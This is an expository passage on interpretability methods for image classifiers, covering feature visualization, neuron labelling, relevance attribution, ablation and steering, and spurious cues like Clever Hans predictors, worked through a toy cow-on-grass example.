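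The picture a developer sees therefore depends partly on the regulariser, R. *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* (2017) calls the regulariser a kind of interpretation made in advance, since it determines which images count as natural before anyone looks at one. Different starting noise can also lead to different pictures, and a neuron that responds to both tall grass and mown lawns may yield a picture of only one of them. *Feature Visualization* (2017) warns that even a real example may show only one "facet" of a feature, and that optimisation generally yields a single extreme example, whereas a dataset contains examples from the whole range of activation. A network's maker can also deliberately make these pictures misleading.

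The argument for synthetic pictures is that they should show what activates a feature, without the things that merely tend to appear alongside it. A picture optimised for the grass neuron should not include a cow, because a cow would not raise the activation. Experiments with people give this argument little support. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski and colleagues (2020) showed participants either synthetic or natural pictures that strongly activate a feature, and asked which of two new pictures would also do so. Participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic pictures and 92% with natural ones, where guessing would give 50%.

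That task may favour natural pictures, because the new pictures were natural too and a participant could succeed by matching whole scenes. A follow-up, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), tested the causal claim more directly by asking participants which of two patches would change the activation more if covered. Accuracy was 67% with synthetic pictures and 60% with no reference pictures. Synthetic pictures had no significant advantage over natural ones. For most developers, natural pictures are the better starting point.

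### Automatic names

Nobody can inspect thousands of neurons by eye, so researchers have automated the naming. Network Dissection, from 2017, used a dataset in which annotators had marked the pixels belonging to each object, part, colour or texture. Let A be the pixels where a neuron is highly active and C the pixels marked with a concept. The neuron gets the concept with the highest overlap, or intersection over union:

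IoU = |A ∩ C| / |A ∪ C|

The score is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they do not overlap. The method can only assign names that the annotators used, and marking pixels is slow.

CLIP-Dissect replaces the annotators with CLIP, a vision-language model trained on captioned pictures. CLIP turns pictures and phrases into vectors, called embeddings, and a picture's embedding is close to those of phrases that describe it. CLIP can therefore estimate how well each word on a list fits each picture. CLIP-Dissect then labels a neuron with the word whose estimates best match the neuron's activations on those pictures.

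Other methods have a language model write the description. MILAN trains a small one to describe the top pictures. MAIA gives a large one tools for finding, generating and editing pictures, so that it can test a guess and revise it. Running MAIA isn't cheap. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues paid about $65 to run it on 100 neurons of a ResNet-50 for *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025). At that rate the whole layer would cost roughly $1,300. *LINE* (2026) also uses a language model to refine labels over several rounds, and needs no training. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) adds contrasting examples to the pictures the describing model receives. For the grass neuron, a useful contrast would be a cow in a barn.

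### SemanticLens, step by step

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these ideas into a procedure for auditing a whole network.

First, the developer collects the m pictures on which neuron k is most active, where m is normally 30 for ImageNet models. Much of each picture has nothing to do with the neuron, so the developer traces the activation back to the pixels that contributed to it and crops away the regions that contributed less than 1% of the maximum. For the grass neuron, this could remove the cow, unless it is standing in the middle of the grass. The cropped pictures form the set Eₖ.

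Next, a vision-language model F turns each crop into an embedding, and the average represents the neuron:

θₖ = (1/m) · Σ F(x), summed over the crops x in Eₖ

Averaging weakens whatever differs between crops, such as a fence in one and a tree in another, but it doesn't weaken a cow that appears in nearly all of them.

The same model also embeds text, so the neuron can now be compared with words. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles:

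cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Phrases such as "an image of a close up of grass" contain words that resemble any picture to some degree. Dreyer and colleagues therefore subtract the similarity to the same phrase with the concept left blank. If θₜ is the embedding of concept t and θ₀ that of the blank phrase, the alignment is

a(t, k) = cos(θₜ, θₖ) − cos(θ₀, θₖ)

Suppose neuron 212 has a similarity of 0.26 to "grass", 0.22 to "cow" and 0.20 to the blank phrase. Subtracting the blank-phrase similarity gives an alignment of 0.06 with "grass" and 0.02 with "cow". To label the neuron, the developer picks the concept with the highest alignment, which here is "grass". To search the network for a concept, the developer picks the neurons with the highest alignment to it. A search for "watermark" found neurons in an ImageNet classifier that respond to text printed over photographs. If no concept's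 alignment exceeds a small cutoff, the neuron stays unlabelled. Dreyer and colleagues set the cutoff at 0.025 in one experiment and 0.01 in another, so "cow" would have passed only in the second.

For an audit, the developer writes two lists. For cows, the valid list might contain "horns" and "wide muzzle", and the spurious list "grass" and "fence". Each neuron gets two scores:

a_valid(k) = the highest a(t, k) over the valid list

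a_spur(k) = the highest a(t, k) over the spurious list

Ideally, every neuron that matters for the prediction has a positive valid score and a negative spurious score. A high spurious score is a warning. A neuron that matches neither the valid nor the spurious list is "unexpected", and someone has to look at its pictures. A set of probes has no category for unexpected neurons. In the audit of one classifier's "ox" class, the unexpected neurons included one that responds to palm trees.

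The categories depend on the developer's lists, though, and on the vision-language model. If that model has itself learned to associate grass with cows, it will place a crop of bare pasture closer to "cow". The unexpected category can also be large because it includes neurons that match nothing well. This happened in VGG-16, an older image classifier, where many neurons were polysemantic or responded to something abstract.

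Dreyer and colleagues propose measures for finding such neurons without looking at every picture. *Clarity* is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of crops from one neuron, with vᵢ as the embedding of crop i:

clarity = [1 / (m(m − 1))] · Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)

*Polysemanticity* is calculated by splitting the crops into two clusters, summing the embeddings in each, and subtracting the cosine similarity of the two sums from 1. It is high when the clusters show different things. *Redundancy* is each neuron's similarity to the most similar other neuron, averaged over the layer. High redundancy doesn't prove that neurons do the same job, since the vision-language model may represent a zebra's stripes and a striped fish similarly even though the classifier has to tell them apart.

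To test whether the measures match human perception, Dreyer and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Some participants picked the odd one out among three groups of crops, others judged which groups had a clear theme, and others counted the themes in a group. After filtering, 218 of 306 results remained. The computed similarity, clarity and polysemanticity correlated with the human answers at above 0.74. Dropping careless answers is reasonable on a platform where people are paid to be quick, but one filter also removed participants whose confidence did not fall as similarity rose, which may have inflated the correlation for similarity.

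The study supports using these measures to sort neurons into those that are easy to interpret and those that are hard, but it provides little evidence about whether the labels are right. Thirty crops of cows on grass would have high clarity and low polysemanticity, yet the label "cow" could still be wrong because the neuron might be responding to the grass.

### Checking the label

A label is a prediction about activations: the neuron should be active when the concept is present and inactive when it is absent. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compare 18 ways of scoring that prediction. *Recall* is the share of strongly activating pictures that contain the concept. *Precision* is the share of pictures with the concept that activate the neuron strongly. IoU can be computed over whole pictures as well as pixels. For four possible labels of the toy grass neuron,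 the scores are:

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU | IoU after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Animal | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cow on grass | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Cow | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.33 |

If a feature responds to grass, the label "animal" is far too broad, but it can still have high recall because every picture in the dataset shows an animal. High precision does not rule out a label that is too narrow, such as "cow on grass". The most common check has long been to ask people whether a label fits the top pictures, which measures only recall.

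Oikarinen and colleagues ran two tests on 18 scores that measure how well a label matches a neuron's activity. Starting from a correct label, they randomly deleted half of its positive marks in one test and doubled the number of pictures marked positive in the other. A sound score should fall in both tests. Only five did so reliably, including IoU and the ordinary correlation between label and activation. Plain accuracy failed because most features are rarely active. If a neuron is active on one picture in a thousand, a label with no positive marks is still 99.9% accurate.

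The last column of the table shows a problem that no choice of score can fix. On the development data, "cow" looks like an excellent label for the grass neuron, with an IoU of 0.90 and a correlation of 0.90. The IoU drops to 0.33 and the correlation to zero only when shape and grass vary independently. Oikarinen and colleagues advise checking labels on different data from those used to produce them, but that is not enough for shortcuts, because "cow" would score well again on new pictures from the same farms.

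An image generator is one source of new data. Dreyer and colleagues used one to make 40 pictures for each label, then measured how strongly the pictures activated the neuron, on a scale from 0 for the worst available label to 1 for the best. On one ResNet-50, with ImageNet class names as candidates, SemanticLens labels averaged 0.75, against 0.71 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.80 for INVERT, which uses labelled pictures. With names of object parts and attributes, SemanticLens scored highest, at 0.49. On VGG networks it scored below both other methods when the list of candidates was long and varied. This check favours labels that are too narrow, since it doesn't measure what else activates the neuron. It may also repeat the original confusion, because a generated photograph of a cow will probably include grass.

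The most demanding check so far tests a label across the whole range of activation. In the crowdsourced study for which they ran MAIA, Oikarinen and colleagues had people mark which pictures contained a label's concept, then correlated those marks with the activations over all inputs. Marking every picture would have cost about $600 per label. They instead chose the most informative pictures and combined the ratings statistically, which reduced the cost to $720 for 1,000 labels.

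The results were poor. Across 200 randomly chosen neurons from two image classifiers, the average correlation ranged from 0.12 to 0.19, depending on the labelling method. Even at 0.19, a label accounts for less than 4% of the variance in activation. The best method, Linear Explanations, is the only one of the five that fits the full range of activations. CLIP-Dissect came second. MAIA and another method based on a language model did no better than simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is partly because these two methods rely on the pictures that activate a neuron most, which makes their descriptions too specific.

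Some of the shortfall comes from the raters, who were wrong about 13% of the time in a pilot, and some from allowing only one concept per neuron. In an automated version of the test, letting one variant of Linear Explanations combine about four concepts raised its average on ResNet-50 from 0.18 to 0.29. Tigges and colleagues reported a seemingly inconsistent 95% accuracy for descriptions of neurons in a language model, but both the network and the test were different. Telling text that activates a neuron from random text is easy even with a description that is much too broad, because random text will rarely fit it.

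A wrong label can mislead the developer's later decisions. If the grass neuron is labelled "cow", the developer will conclude that the classifier relies on cows and approve it. If it is labelled "green", the developer may test the classifier on dry summer pastures, find that it still works, and never test it on cows in a barn. Errors can also be subtle. Dreyer and colleagues labelled one neuron "long fur", then found that it drew on a grass feature in the layer below, which suggests that it responds to long-furred animals on grass.

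The easiest safeguard is to look for pictures that fit only one of the rival labels. For "cow" and "grass", these are a cow in a barn and a grassy field with no cows. The toy neuron's activation is 0 on the first and 1 on the second, so two pictures are enough to show that it responds to grass rather than cows. A real neuron requires more pictures, at several strengths of activation, and the developer has to think of the rival label first.

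## How can one tell whether a feature drives the predictions?

Suppose the developer has correctly labelled neuron 212 as responding to grass. The classifier's predictions might still not depend on that neuron, since a network can encode a feature without using it.

Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, tested this on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They gave each picture one of ten colours, varied how closely the colour followed the type of garment over six levels, and trained five networks at each level. A linear probe fitted to each network's activations could identify the colour, even when the colours were random and therefore useless for identifying the garment.

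Early layers process coloured pixels, and training puts little pressure on a network to erase colour information that does no harm. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, calls this "leftover" information from earlier processing. Walker and colleagues also give a short proof that a probe's success cannot prove that a feature drives the predictions. Even if a layer separates red garments from blue ones perfectly, a later layer can map both to the same output, for instance by giving zero weight to the direction that separates them.

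To fix this, they probe slopes instead of activations. For each picture, they compute how much a small change in each activation would change the summed outputs of the later layers. A probe on these slopes, which they call centroids, could identify the colour only to the extent that colour helped with the task. However, slopes differ between pictures only if the later layers are nonlinear. In the toy cow classifier, the slope is 1 for shape and 2 for grass in every picture, so a probe on the slopes could not tell pasture from barn, even though grass decides every answer.

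A probe can also pick the wrong direction for a feature that the network does use. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) probed the language model Llama-2-7B for the birth years of named people. A probe with no penalty on large weights fitted the years best. To test a direction, they ran the model on one person's name, replaced the activation along that direction with the value from another person's name, and checked whether the predicted decade of birth moved towards the second person's. The mean squared error was 13.7 with the unpenalised probe, the same as with no intervention. It was 7.1 with a suitable penalty, and 6.4 with a direction trained directly on the results of these swaps.

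The formula for the probe's weights explains the failure. Along each of a set of uncorrelated directions, the weight is

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the covariance between the activation and the birth year, σ² is the activation's variance, λ is the strength of the penalty and n is the number of examples. Without the penalty, a direction that barely varies can get an enormous weight from a tiny, accidental covariance. New data don't always expose this. In a second experiment, on a small transformer, the unpenalised probe was also more accurate on held-out data and still had almost no effect on the output.

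This is in tension with whitening, which removes the advantage of high-variance directions and so may lead a probe to use low-variance directions that don't affect the network's predictions. A developer who wants to train an accurate new classifier on the activations may therefore need different settings from one who wants to know what the old classifier relies on.

### Measures of relevance

The relevance of a feature is how much it contributes to a prediction. For a feature in the last layer, a simple measure is its activation times its output weight:

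rₖ = hₖ · wₖ

The score is exactly the sum of these terms plus a constant. For a cow on grass in the toy classifier, shape contributes 1, grass contributes 2 and the constant is −1.5, so the score is 1.5.

The measure assumes that the feature feeds directly into the score and that an activation of zero is neutral. The second assumption fails for a cow in a barn, where grass contributes 0 even though the missing grass causes the wrong answer. Measuring the activation from its average of 0.5 gives grass a contribution of 2 × (0 − 0.5) = −1, which reflects that its absence lowered the score.

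Selecting features by their weights alone, without their activations, works poorly. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a language model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, that was instructed to judge factual statements incorrectly. Ablating the 16 SAE features whose directions most closely matched that of a probe for truth changed the model's answer on 6.1% of statements. When they also used activations to select the 16 features, ablation changed the answer on 17.6%.

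For features in earlier layers there is no single output weight, so developers use the gradient, the slope of the score with respect to the activation:

rₖ = hₖ · ∂z/∂hₖ

Here z is the score of the class. One backward pass computes gradient times activation for every neuron, which takes little enough compute for a first ranking. The product estimates how much the score would fall if the activation went to zero, assuming the slope stays constant. Suppose g is the amount of grass and a later layer computes 1 − max(0, 1 − g). On a meadow with g = 2, this equals 1 and the slope is zero, so gradient times activation assigns grass a relevance of zero. Yet removing the grass would reduce the value from 1 to 0.

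### TCAV

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) to measure the influence of a concept on a whole class. The developer takes the concept's direction v, of length 1, and computes how fast the class score rises along it for each picture x:

S(x) = ∇z(h(x)) · v

The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which S(x) is positive. Even a random set of pictures yields a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures for comparison. They keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. On a dataset built so that they knew roughly how much each concept mattered, the TCAV scores closely tracked each concept's importance.

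The TCAV score ignores the size of the effect. In the toy classifier, S is 2 for grass and 1 for shape on every cow picture, so both concepts get the maximum score of 1. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021), a paper on attacks against TCAV, describes a variant that averages S instead of counting how often it is positive. This variant would give 2 for grass and 1 for shape, but it still would not show that shape never changes the label.

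TCAV also assumes that v stands for the right concept. A "shape" direction fitted to cows on grass may point halfway between shape and grass. Its S is then (1 + 2)/√2 ≈ 2.12, higher than the S for grass itself. Repeating the test with new random pictures would not help, because the mistake would be the same each time.

Researchers disagree about whether TCAV measures a network's use of a concept. Dreyer and colleagues say that it does, unlike a probe. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, say that it finds correlations and cannot show that a concept drives decisions. Each description fits half of the method, because the direction comes from correlations in the example pictures but the slope comes from the network's own computation. A positive slope means that a small push along v would raise the score, but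 pictures may not differ enough along v to change the answer.

### Concept relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the class score and works backwards, dividing each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it. In its simplest form, neuron i receives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₘ aₘwₘⱼ] · Rⱼ

where aᵢ is its activation, wᵢⱼ is its weight into neuron j of the next layer, and the fraction is its share of neuron j's total input. At the end, every pixel has a relevance, which the developer can display as a heatmap.

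The heatmap shows where the decisive pixels are but not what the network recognised there, because it combines the contributions of all neurons. Concept relevance propagation (CRP) separates these contributions (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022, *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*). At a chosen layer, the developer sets the relevance of every neuron except one to zero, then continues propagating relevance back to the input. This gives a heatmap for that neuron alone, written R(x|θ), where θ lists the class and the neurons kept. The sum of the heatmap's pixel values is the neuron's contribution to the prediction.

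For a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the ordinary heatmap mainly highlighted the head. CRP showed that the largest contribution came from a neuron for dotted texture, which responded to the body, and that a neuron for red spots responded to a red stripe in the tail as well as to the head.

The same procedure works between layers. For a photograph of a bee-eater, Achtibat and colleagues traced a neuron they called "animal on branch" back to neurons for horizontal wood and colourful feathers. A developer could use this to check whether grass activates an apparent "cow" neuron.

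CRP assumes that the rule for dividing relevance reflects how the network computes. In a ReLU network without bias terms, the simplest rule gives the same numbers as gradient times activation, so it fails in the same cases. Practical versions use modified rules, and two developers who choose different ones can get different relevances from the same network. The method also needs rules for each type of layer. Dreyer and colleagues had none for vision transformers when they built SemanticLens, so they approximated the relevant regions from activation maps.

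A neuron can be highly active without being highly relevant to the prediction. A neuron for black eyes is active on birds, cats and dogs, but may matter for only some classes. Achtibat and colleagues therefore suggest choosing example pictures by relevance rather than activation. For the grass neuron, the developer would then see the pictures in which grass contributed most to the prediction "cow".

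### Ablating the grass feature

All these measures are calculations about the network as it stands. An intervention changes an activation and runs the remaining layers to see what happens. In the toy classifier, with score s + 2g − 1.5, the developer can ablate grass by fixing g at the same value for every picture:

| Value of g | Score for a cow | Score for another animal | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
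| 0 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 50% |
| 0.5 (its mean) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 100% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 50% |

Setting g to zero makes every score negative, so the classifier never predicts "cow" and accuracy falls from 95% to 50%. The developer concludes that the model needs the grass feature to classify accurately. If g is set to its mean instead, the score becomes s − 0.5 and accuracy rises to 100%, which leads the developer to conclude that using the feature lowers accuracy.

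Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. Zero is the normal activation for a picture without grass, so setting g to zero is like putting every animal in a barn, where the classifier does fail. Setting g to 0.5 removes the information that grass carries, but it also shifts the threshold from −1.5 to −0.5, which lets shape alone decide. Any value between 0.25 and 0.75 would also let shape decide. Mean ablation therefore shows that the network encodes shape well enough to classify every animal, but not how the unmodified classifier will behave on a farm with barns.

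Accuracy can hide how much an ablation changes. Setting s to zero leaves accuracy at 95%, although it lowers the score of every cow. Holding g at its mean changes 5% of the answers, all from wrong to right. Holding g at zero changes 50% of the answers, including 2.5% that were originally wrong.

### Turning a feature up or down

The developer can scale a feature instead of removing it. If the weight on grass is multiplied by 1 − α, a sheep on grass scores 0.5 − 2α and a cow on grass scores 1.5 − 2α. The network starts classifying the sheep correctly at α = 0.25, which raises accuracy to 97.5%. It starts misclassifying the cow at α = 0.75, which lowers accuracy to 50%. Testing only full removal, at α = 1, would miss the improvement between these two values.

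Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, applies this idea to real image classifiers. Flovik trained an SAE on the last layer before the output of a ResNet-18, a small image classifier, using ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. To suppress an SAE feature, Flovik multiplies each output weight wⱼ by max(0, 1 − α|cⱼ|), where cⱼ is the share of neuron j in the feature's direction. The critical suppression threshold is the α at which the neurons' total contribution to the class score, leaving out the constant, reaches zero. For small α it is approximately

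α_crit ≈ Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ / Σⱼ |cⱼ|wⱼxⱼ

where xⱼ is the activation of neuron j. A low value means that the class depends heavily on the feature in that picture.

Suppressing the main feature of the "church" class reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero and left the other classes mostly unaffected. Ten SAEs with different starting values gave similar curves. This is good evidence that the intervention works, but the result is less surprising than it sounds because the main feature of a class so close to the output may be little more than the network's prediction of that class. The edit also weakens entire neurons, so it can affect other features that share them.

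The threshold also differs from the point at which the answer changes. For the toy cow on grass, the label flips at α = 0.75, but the formula gives a threshold of 3/2 = 1.5. There is no true threshold in this case, because the weight on grass reaches zero at α = 1 and shape still contributes 1. Flovik therefore also reports the α at which accuracy on the class falls to 50%. The two values agreed fairly well for the ResNet. For a vision transformer, the approximation failed on most pictures, and answers changed well before the class's evidence was gone. Flovik suggests that low thresholds might reveal vulnerability to adversarial perturbations, but this has not yet been tested.

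### Swapping activations between inputs

A developer can copy an activation from another picture instead of choosing an artificial value. If the developer gives the toy classifier a picture of a cow on grass but replaces g with its value from a picture of a barn, the answer changes to "not cow". When the developer copies g from randomly chosen pictures, the answer always follows the copied value, and accuracy averages 50%.

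In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) used swaps on a vision transformer trained to count black squares and rectangles. Such a network divides a picture into patches, keeps a list of activations for each, and computes its answer from an extra list, the CLS token, which gathers information from the patches. Huang and Chang ran the network on a picture with two objects and on the same picture with one object missing. Then they copied the activations for the object that appears in both pictures from the first run into the second.

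In the middle layers, swapping the patch's activations changed the count from 1 to 2, even though the patch showed the same object in both pictures. The activations must therefore have carried information about the total. Yet probes predicted the exact count poorly from such patches at that depth. In the final layers the probes were over 90% accurate, but swapping the same activations no longer had any effect. Probes on the CLS token were also accurate from the middle layers onwards, but swapping the token changed the count only near the end. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that the network had finished moving the information out of the patches by the final layers.

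The probes' poor results are a little less puzzling given that they had to choose among ten counts, while the swap only had to turn 1 into 2. An activation that signalled only "more than one object" could be enough for the swap but not for the probes. Still, the result shows a risk in ablating a feature at the layer where a probe reads it best. If a developer ablates grass there, the later layers may no longer be using it, and the developer may wrongly conclude that the classifier doesn't rely on grass.

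For a feature with continuous values, the developer can shift the activations along the probe's direction until the probe gives the value expected for a different input. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) uses this method to test whether a model that controls actions depends on a feature, and treats that as a stronger claim than saying that a probe can read the feature.

### Interventions on features in vision models

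An SAE reconstructs activation vectors imperfectly, so replacing a vector with its reconstruction would change the output even if the developer changed no features. To avoid this when intervening on a feature, Stevens and colleagues first compute what the SAE leaves out. They then change the feature, decode the result and add the missing part back. The new vector differs from the original only along the feature's direction.

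One test used CLIP, a vision-language model, with a bird classifier on top. Turning down a "blue feathers" feature in a picture of a blue jay changed the classifier's prediction to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Another test suppressed a "sand" feature in DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. A classifier that labels each part of a picture then marked the sand as "earth" or "water", and its labels for the rest of the picture stayed much the same.

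These changes are what a person would predict, which supports both the features' labels and the claim that they influence the predictions. But Stevens and colleagues present mostly individual examples, and don't report how often such edits succeed or how often editing an unrelated feature would have the same effect.

Tiwari and colleagues make that comparison for their language model. Only about 12% of the features that best matched the truth probe were also among those with the largest gradients. Ablating features on both lists changed 13–27% of answers, depending on how many were removed. Ablating the same number from the probe's list alone changed about 6%, and ablating random features changed 1%. The model still answered either "True" or "False" throughout, which matters because an intervention that breaks the model will also change its answers. For an image classifier, the equivalent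 would be to check that ablating a grass feature doesn't change predictions for pictures of cars.

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, measured how many features can control the output when turned up. They set one feature to a high value in every patch and compared the probabilities that CLIP assigned to 5,000 words before and after. Steerability is the sum of the squared changes, averaged over pictures:

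S_f = (1/N) · Σᵢ Σᵥ (P̃ᵢᵥ − Pᵢᵥ)²

where Pᵢᵥ and P̃ᵢᵥ are the probabilities of word v for picture i before and after the change. If all the probability moves to one new word, the score is about 1. If it spreads evenly over n words, the score is about 1/n.

With a cutoff of 0.10, about 10–15% of neurons and SAE features in the deeper layers were steerable. In one sample of 12,000 features, 1,322 passed the cutoff and about 100 could shift nearly all the probability to a single concept. The SAE's advantage was that it had more features. In a sample of a quarter of the SAE features and a quarter of the neurons, the features gave access to about 550 of the words and the neurons to about 50.

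The other 85–90% may still affect predictions. A feature that shifts probability evenly towards 20 words scores only about 0.05 and fails the cutoff. Others may work only in combination, or may represent something outside the vocabulary. A developer looking for shortcuts also wants to know whether predictions on ordinary pictures depend on a feature, rather than whether an extreme value of it can dominate the output.

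### Activations outside their normal range

Joseph and colleagues set features to 150, the point beyond which the output stopped changing. They acknowledge that this may push the network too far from anything it normally computes. Emneby and colleagues cite earlier work showing that unnatural values can activate pathways a network never otherwise uses, in which case the effect is real but is little evidence of how the network normally operates. To limit this risk, they swapped in only values that the model had produced for another person.

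Mean ablation can have the same problem. In the toy classifier, grass is either 0 or 1, so no picture gives the mean value of 0.5. A more complicated network might respond to that value in a way that has nothing to do with grass.

Even a swap can create an unnatural combination. If every cow in the training data stood on grass, a cow's shape combined with the grass feature's value from a photograph of a barn would be new to the network, though each value is common by itself. A developer looking for shortcuts can't avoid such combinations, because they might occur on a new farm. The best check is to test the classifier on a few real photographs of cows in barns. If it responds to them as it did to the swapped activations, the swap was a fair substitute for real images.

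### Redundancy and backup features

Ablating a feature can have no effect because another feature carries the same information. Flovik found a "tower" feature that responded both to churches and to old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it reduced accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly affected churches. Flovik attributes this to churches having other recognisable parts, such as steeples and stained glass. The feature may contribute to the score in both classes but be necessary only for petrol pumps.

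Suppose the cow classifier had two identical grass neurons, and the last layer used only the larger of their activations. Ablating either neuron alone would not change the predictions. A developer who tested neurons one at a time would conclude that neither drives the predictions, although together they determine every one.

A backup feature is harder to detect because it is inactive until something else fails. For example, a network might have a second grass signal, e, and a later neuron that computes b = max(0, e − g). Normally e and g are equal, so b is 0 and has no relevance by any measure that multiplies by activation. If the developer sets g to zero, b rises to 1 on every picture with grass. If b has a weight of 2, the score doesn't change, and the developer could wrongly conclude that grass is irrelevant.

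Testing features in groups catches the first case, and repeating the relevance calculation after an ablation can catch the second. Another option is the reverse test from the comparison of neurons and SAE features on Llama, which keeps a small set of features and ablates all the others. If the grass features alone reproduce the classifier's answers, they are sufficient to drive them. But features in a group can offset each other. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, the effect of ablation grew up to about 96 features and then shrank, because the features further down the list pushed the answer the other way.

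A weak result therefore has several possible explanations. When Joseph and colleagues used a strict rule to choose SAE features for the background in CLIP and ablated them, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose only from 22.4% to 24.6% at the best layer. Background information may have survived in other features or in the part of the activations that the SAE doesn't reconstruct. The ablated features may also have carried some information about the birds. We can't tell which explanation is right from accuracy alone.

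### One prediction or the whole dataset

A feature can decide one prediction and still have little relevance on average. Suppose a watermark appears in 1% of the pictures and adds 3 to the score when present, while a texture adds 0.1 to the score of every picture. Their average contributions are 0.03 and 0.1, so a ranking by averages puts the harmless texture first. Positive and negative contributions can also cancel in an average. Measured from its mean, the grass feature in the toy example contributes +1 for half of the development pictures and −1 for the other half, which averages to zero. Averaging the absolute values avoids this cancellation and gives 1.

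Kim and colleagues prefer a measure for a whole class because explanations of single pictures can contradict each other, and someone would have to inspect them all to draw a general conclusion. Achtibat and colleagues point out that a general account of what a network has learned doesn't show which features it used for a particular picture. A developer can use a measure for a whole class to decide which features to investigate, and explanations of single pictures to find the pictures those features affect.

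A feature's relevance across a dataset also depends on the mix of examples in that dataset. Fixing g at 0.5 changes 5% of the toy classifier's answers on the development pictures, but would change 50% in the region with the barns. A developer who sees only the 5% figure could easily dismiss grass as a minor influence. Reporting results for each group avoids this problem, because the ablation changes every answer for cows off grass and for other animals on grass, and none for the rest, however common each group is.

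## Which unwanted cues have been found in trained classifiers?

The cow classifier that relies on grass is a hypothetical example. Researchers have also searched real classifiers that nobody had tampered with, and most of these searches found cues the developers had not intended. Only some of the studies tested whether such cues make a classifier fail.

### Clever Hans classifiers

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses accurately. One was a neural network, and the other was an older design based on Fisher vectors, which summarise the statistics of small patches of a picture. Layer-wise relevance propagation produced heatmaps of the pixels that were decisive for each classifier.

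The neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and its rider, but for some pictures the older classifier's heatmap highlighted a source tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. Removing the tag greatly lowered the "horse" score, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the classification from "car" to "horse". Researchers call a model like this a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.

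Lapuschkin and colleagues used an algorithm to sort heatmaps into clusters, since nobody can read thousands of them. The older classifier's horse heatmaps fell into four groups: horses with riders, hurdles and other riding equipment, tags in upright pictures, and tags in wide ones. The same procedure then revealed that the neural network used padding at the edges of pictures to recognise aeroplanes. The network accepts only square pictures, so others need padding, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. The network's output changed a lot when the researchers padded the pictures differently. They had missed this cue when they earlier looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

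Later searches started from hidden features instead of heatmaps.

### Neurons in ImageNet classifiers

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) examined the last-layer neurons of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, because neurons in such networks tend to be easier to interpret. For each class, they multiplied each neuron's average activation by its output weight and kept the five neurons with the highest results. Five Mechanical Turk workers then judged whether each neuron responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. They based this on the images that activated the neuron most, shown with heatmaps and with versions altered to activate it more. If most of the workers chose a separate object or the background, the neuron counted as spurious for that class.

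Across 232 classes, the workers judged 160 of 1,160 neurons spurious, and 93 classes had at least one. For "band aid", one spurious feature was fingers. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five neurons were spurious. These proportions don't apply to ImageNet as a whole, because Singla and Feizi chose the classes on which several models did best or worst. They also found more spurious neurons at the fourth and fifth ranks than at higher ranks, so a search limited to the top five probably misses some.

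To see whether an ordinary ResNet-50 relied on the same features, they added noise to the part of each picture that a neuron responded to. The network recognised drakes (male ducks) with 95.4% accuracy. Noise over any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise over any of the core regions, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes, some spurious region caused a drop at least 20% higher than some core region did. This count is lenient because it can compare the most damaging spurious region with the least damaging core region. On average across classes, four standard classifiers lost about as much accuracy from noise in spurious regions as in core regions.

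The drake result is good evidence that the network uses the water, but it doesn't show what the network would predict for a duck on a lawn or a pond with no duck.

### When a relevant cue causes errors

Two versions of the cow classifier show why those are separate questions. Both give shape and grass a weight of 1 and differ only in the constant.

| Picture | Score s + g − 0.5 | Score s + g − 1.5 |
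|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 1.5, cow (right) | 0.5, cow (right) |
| Cow off grass | 0.5, cow (right) | −0.5, not cow (wrong) |
| Other animal on grass | 0.5, cow (wrong) | −0.5, not cow (right) |
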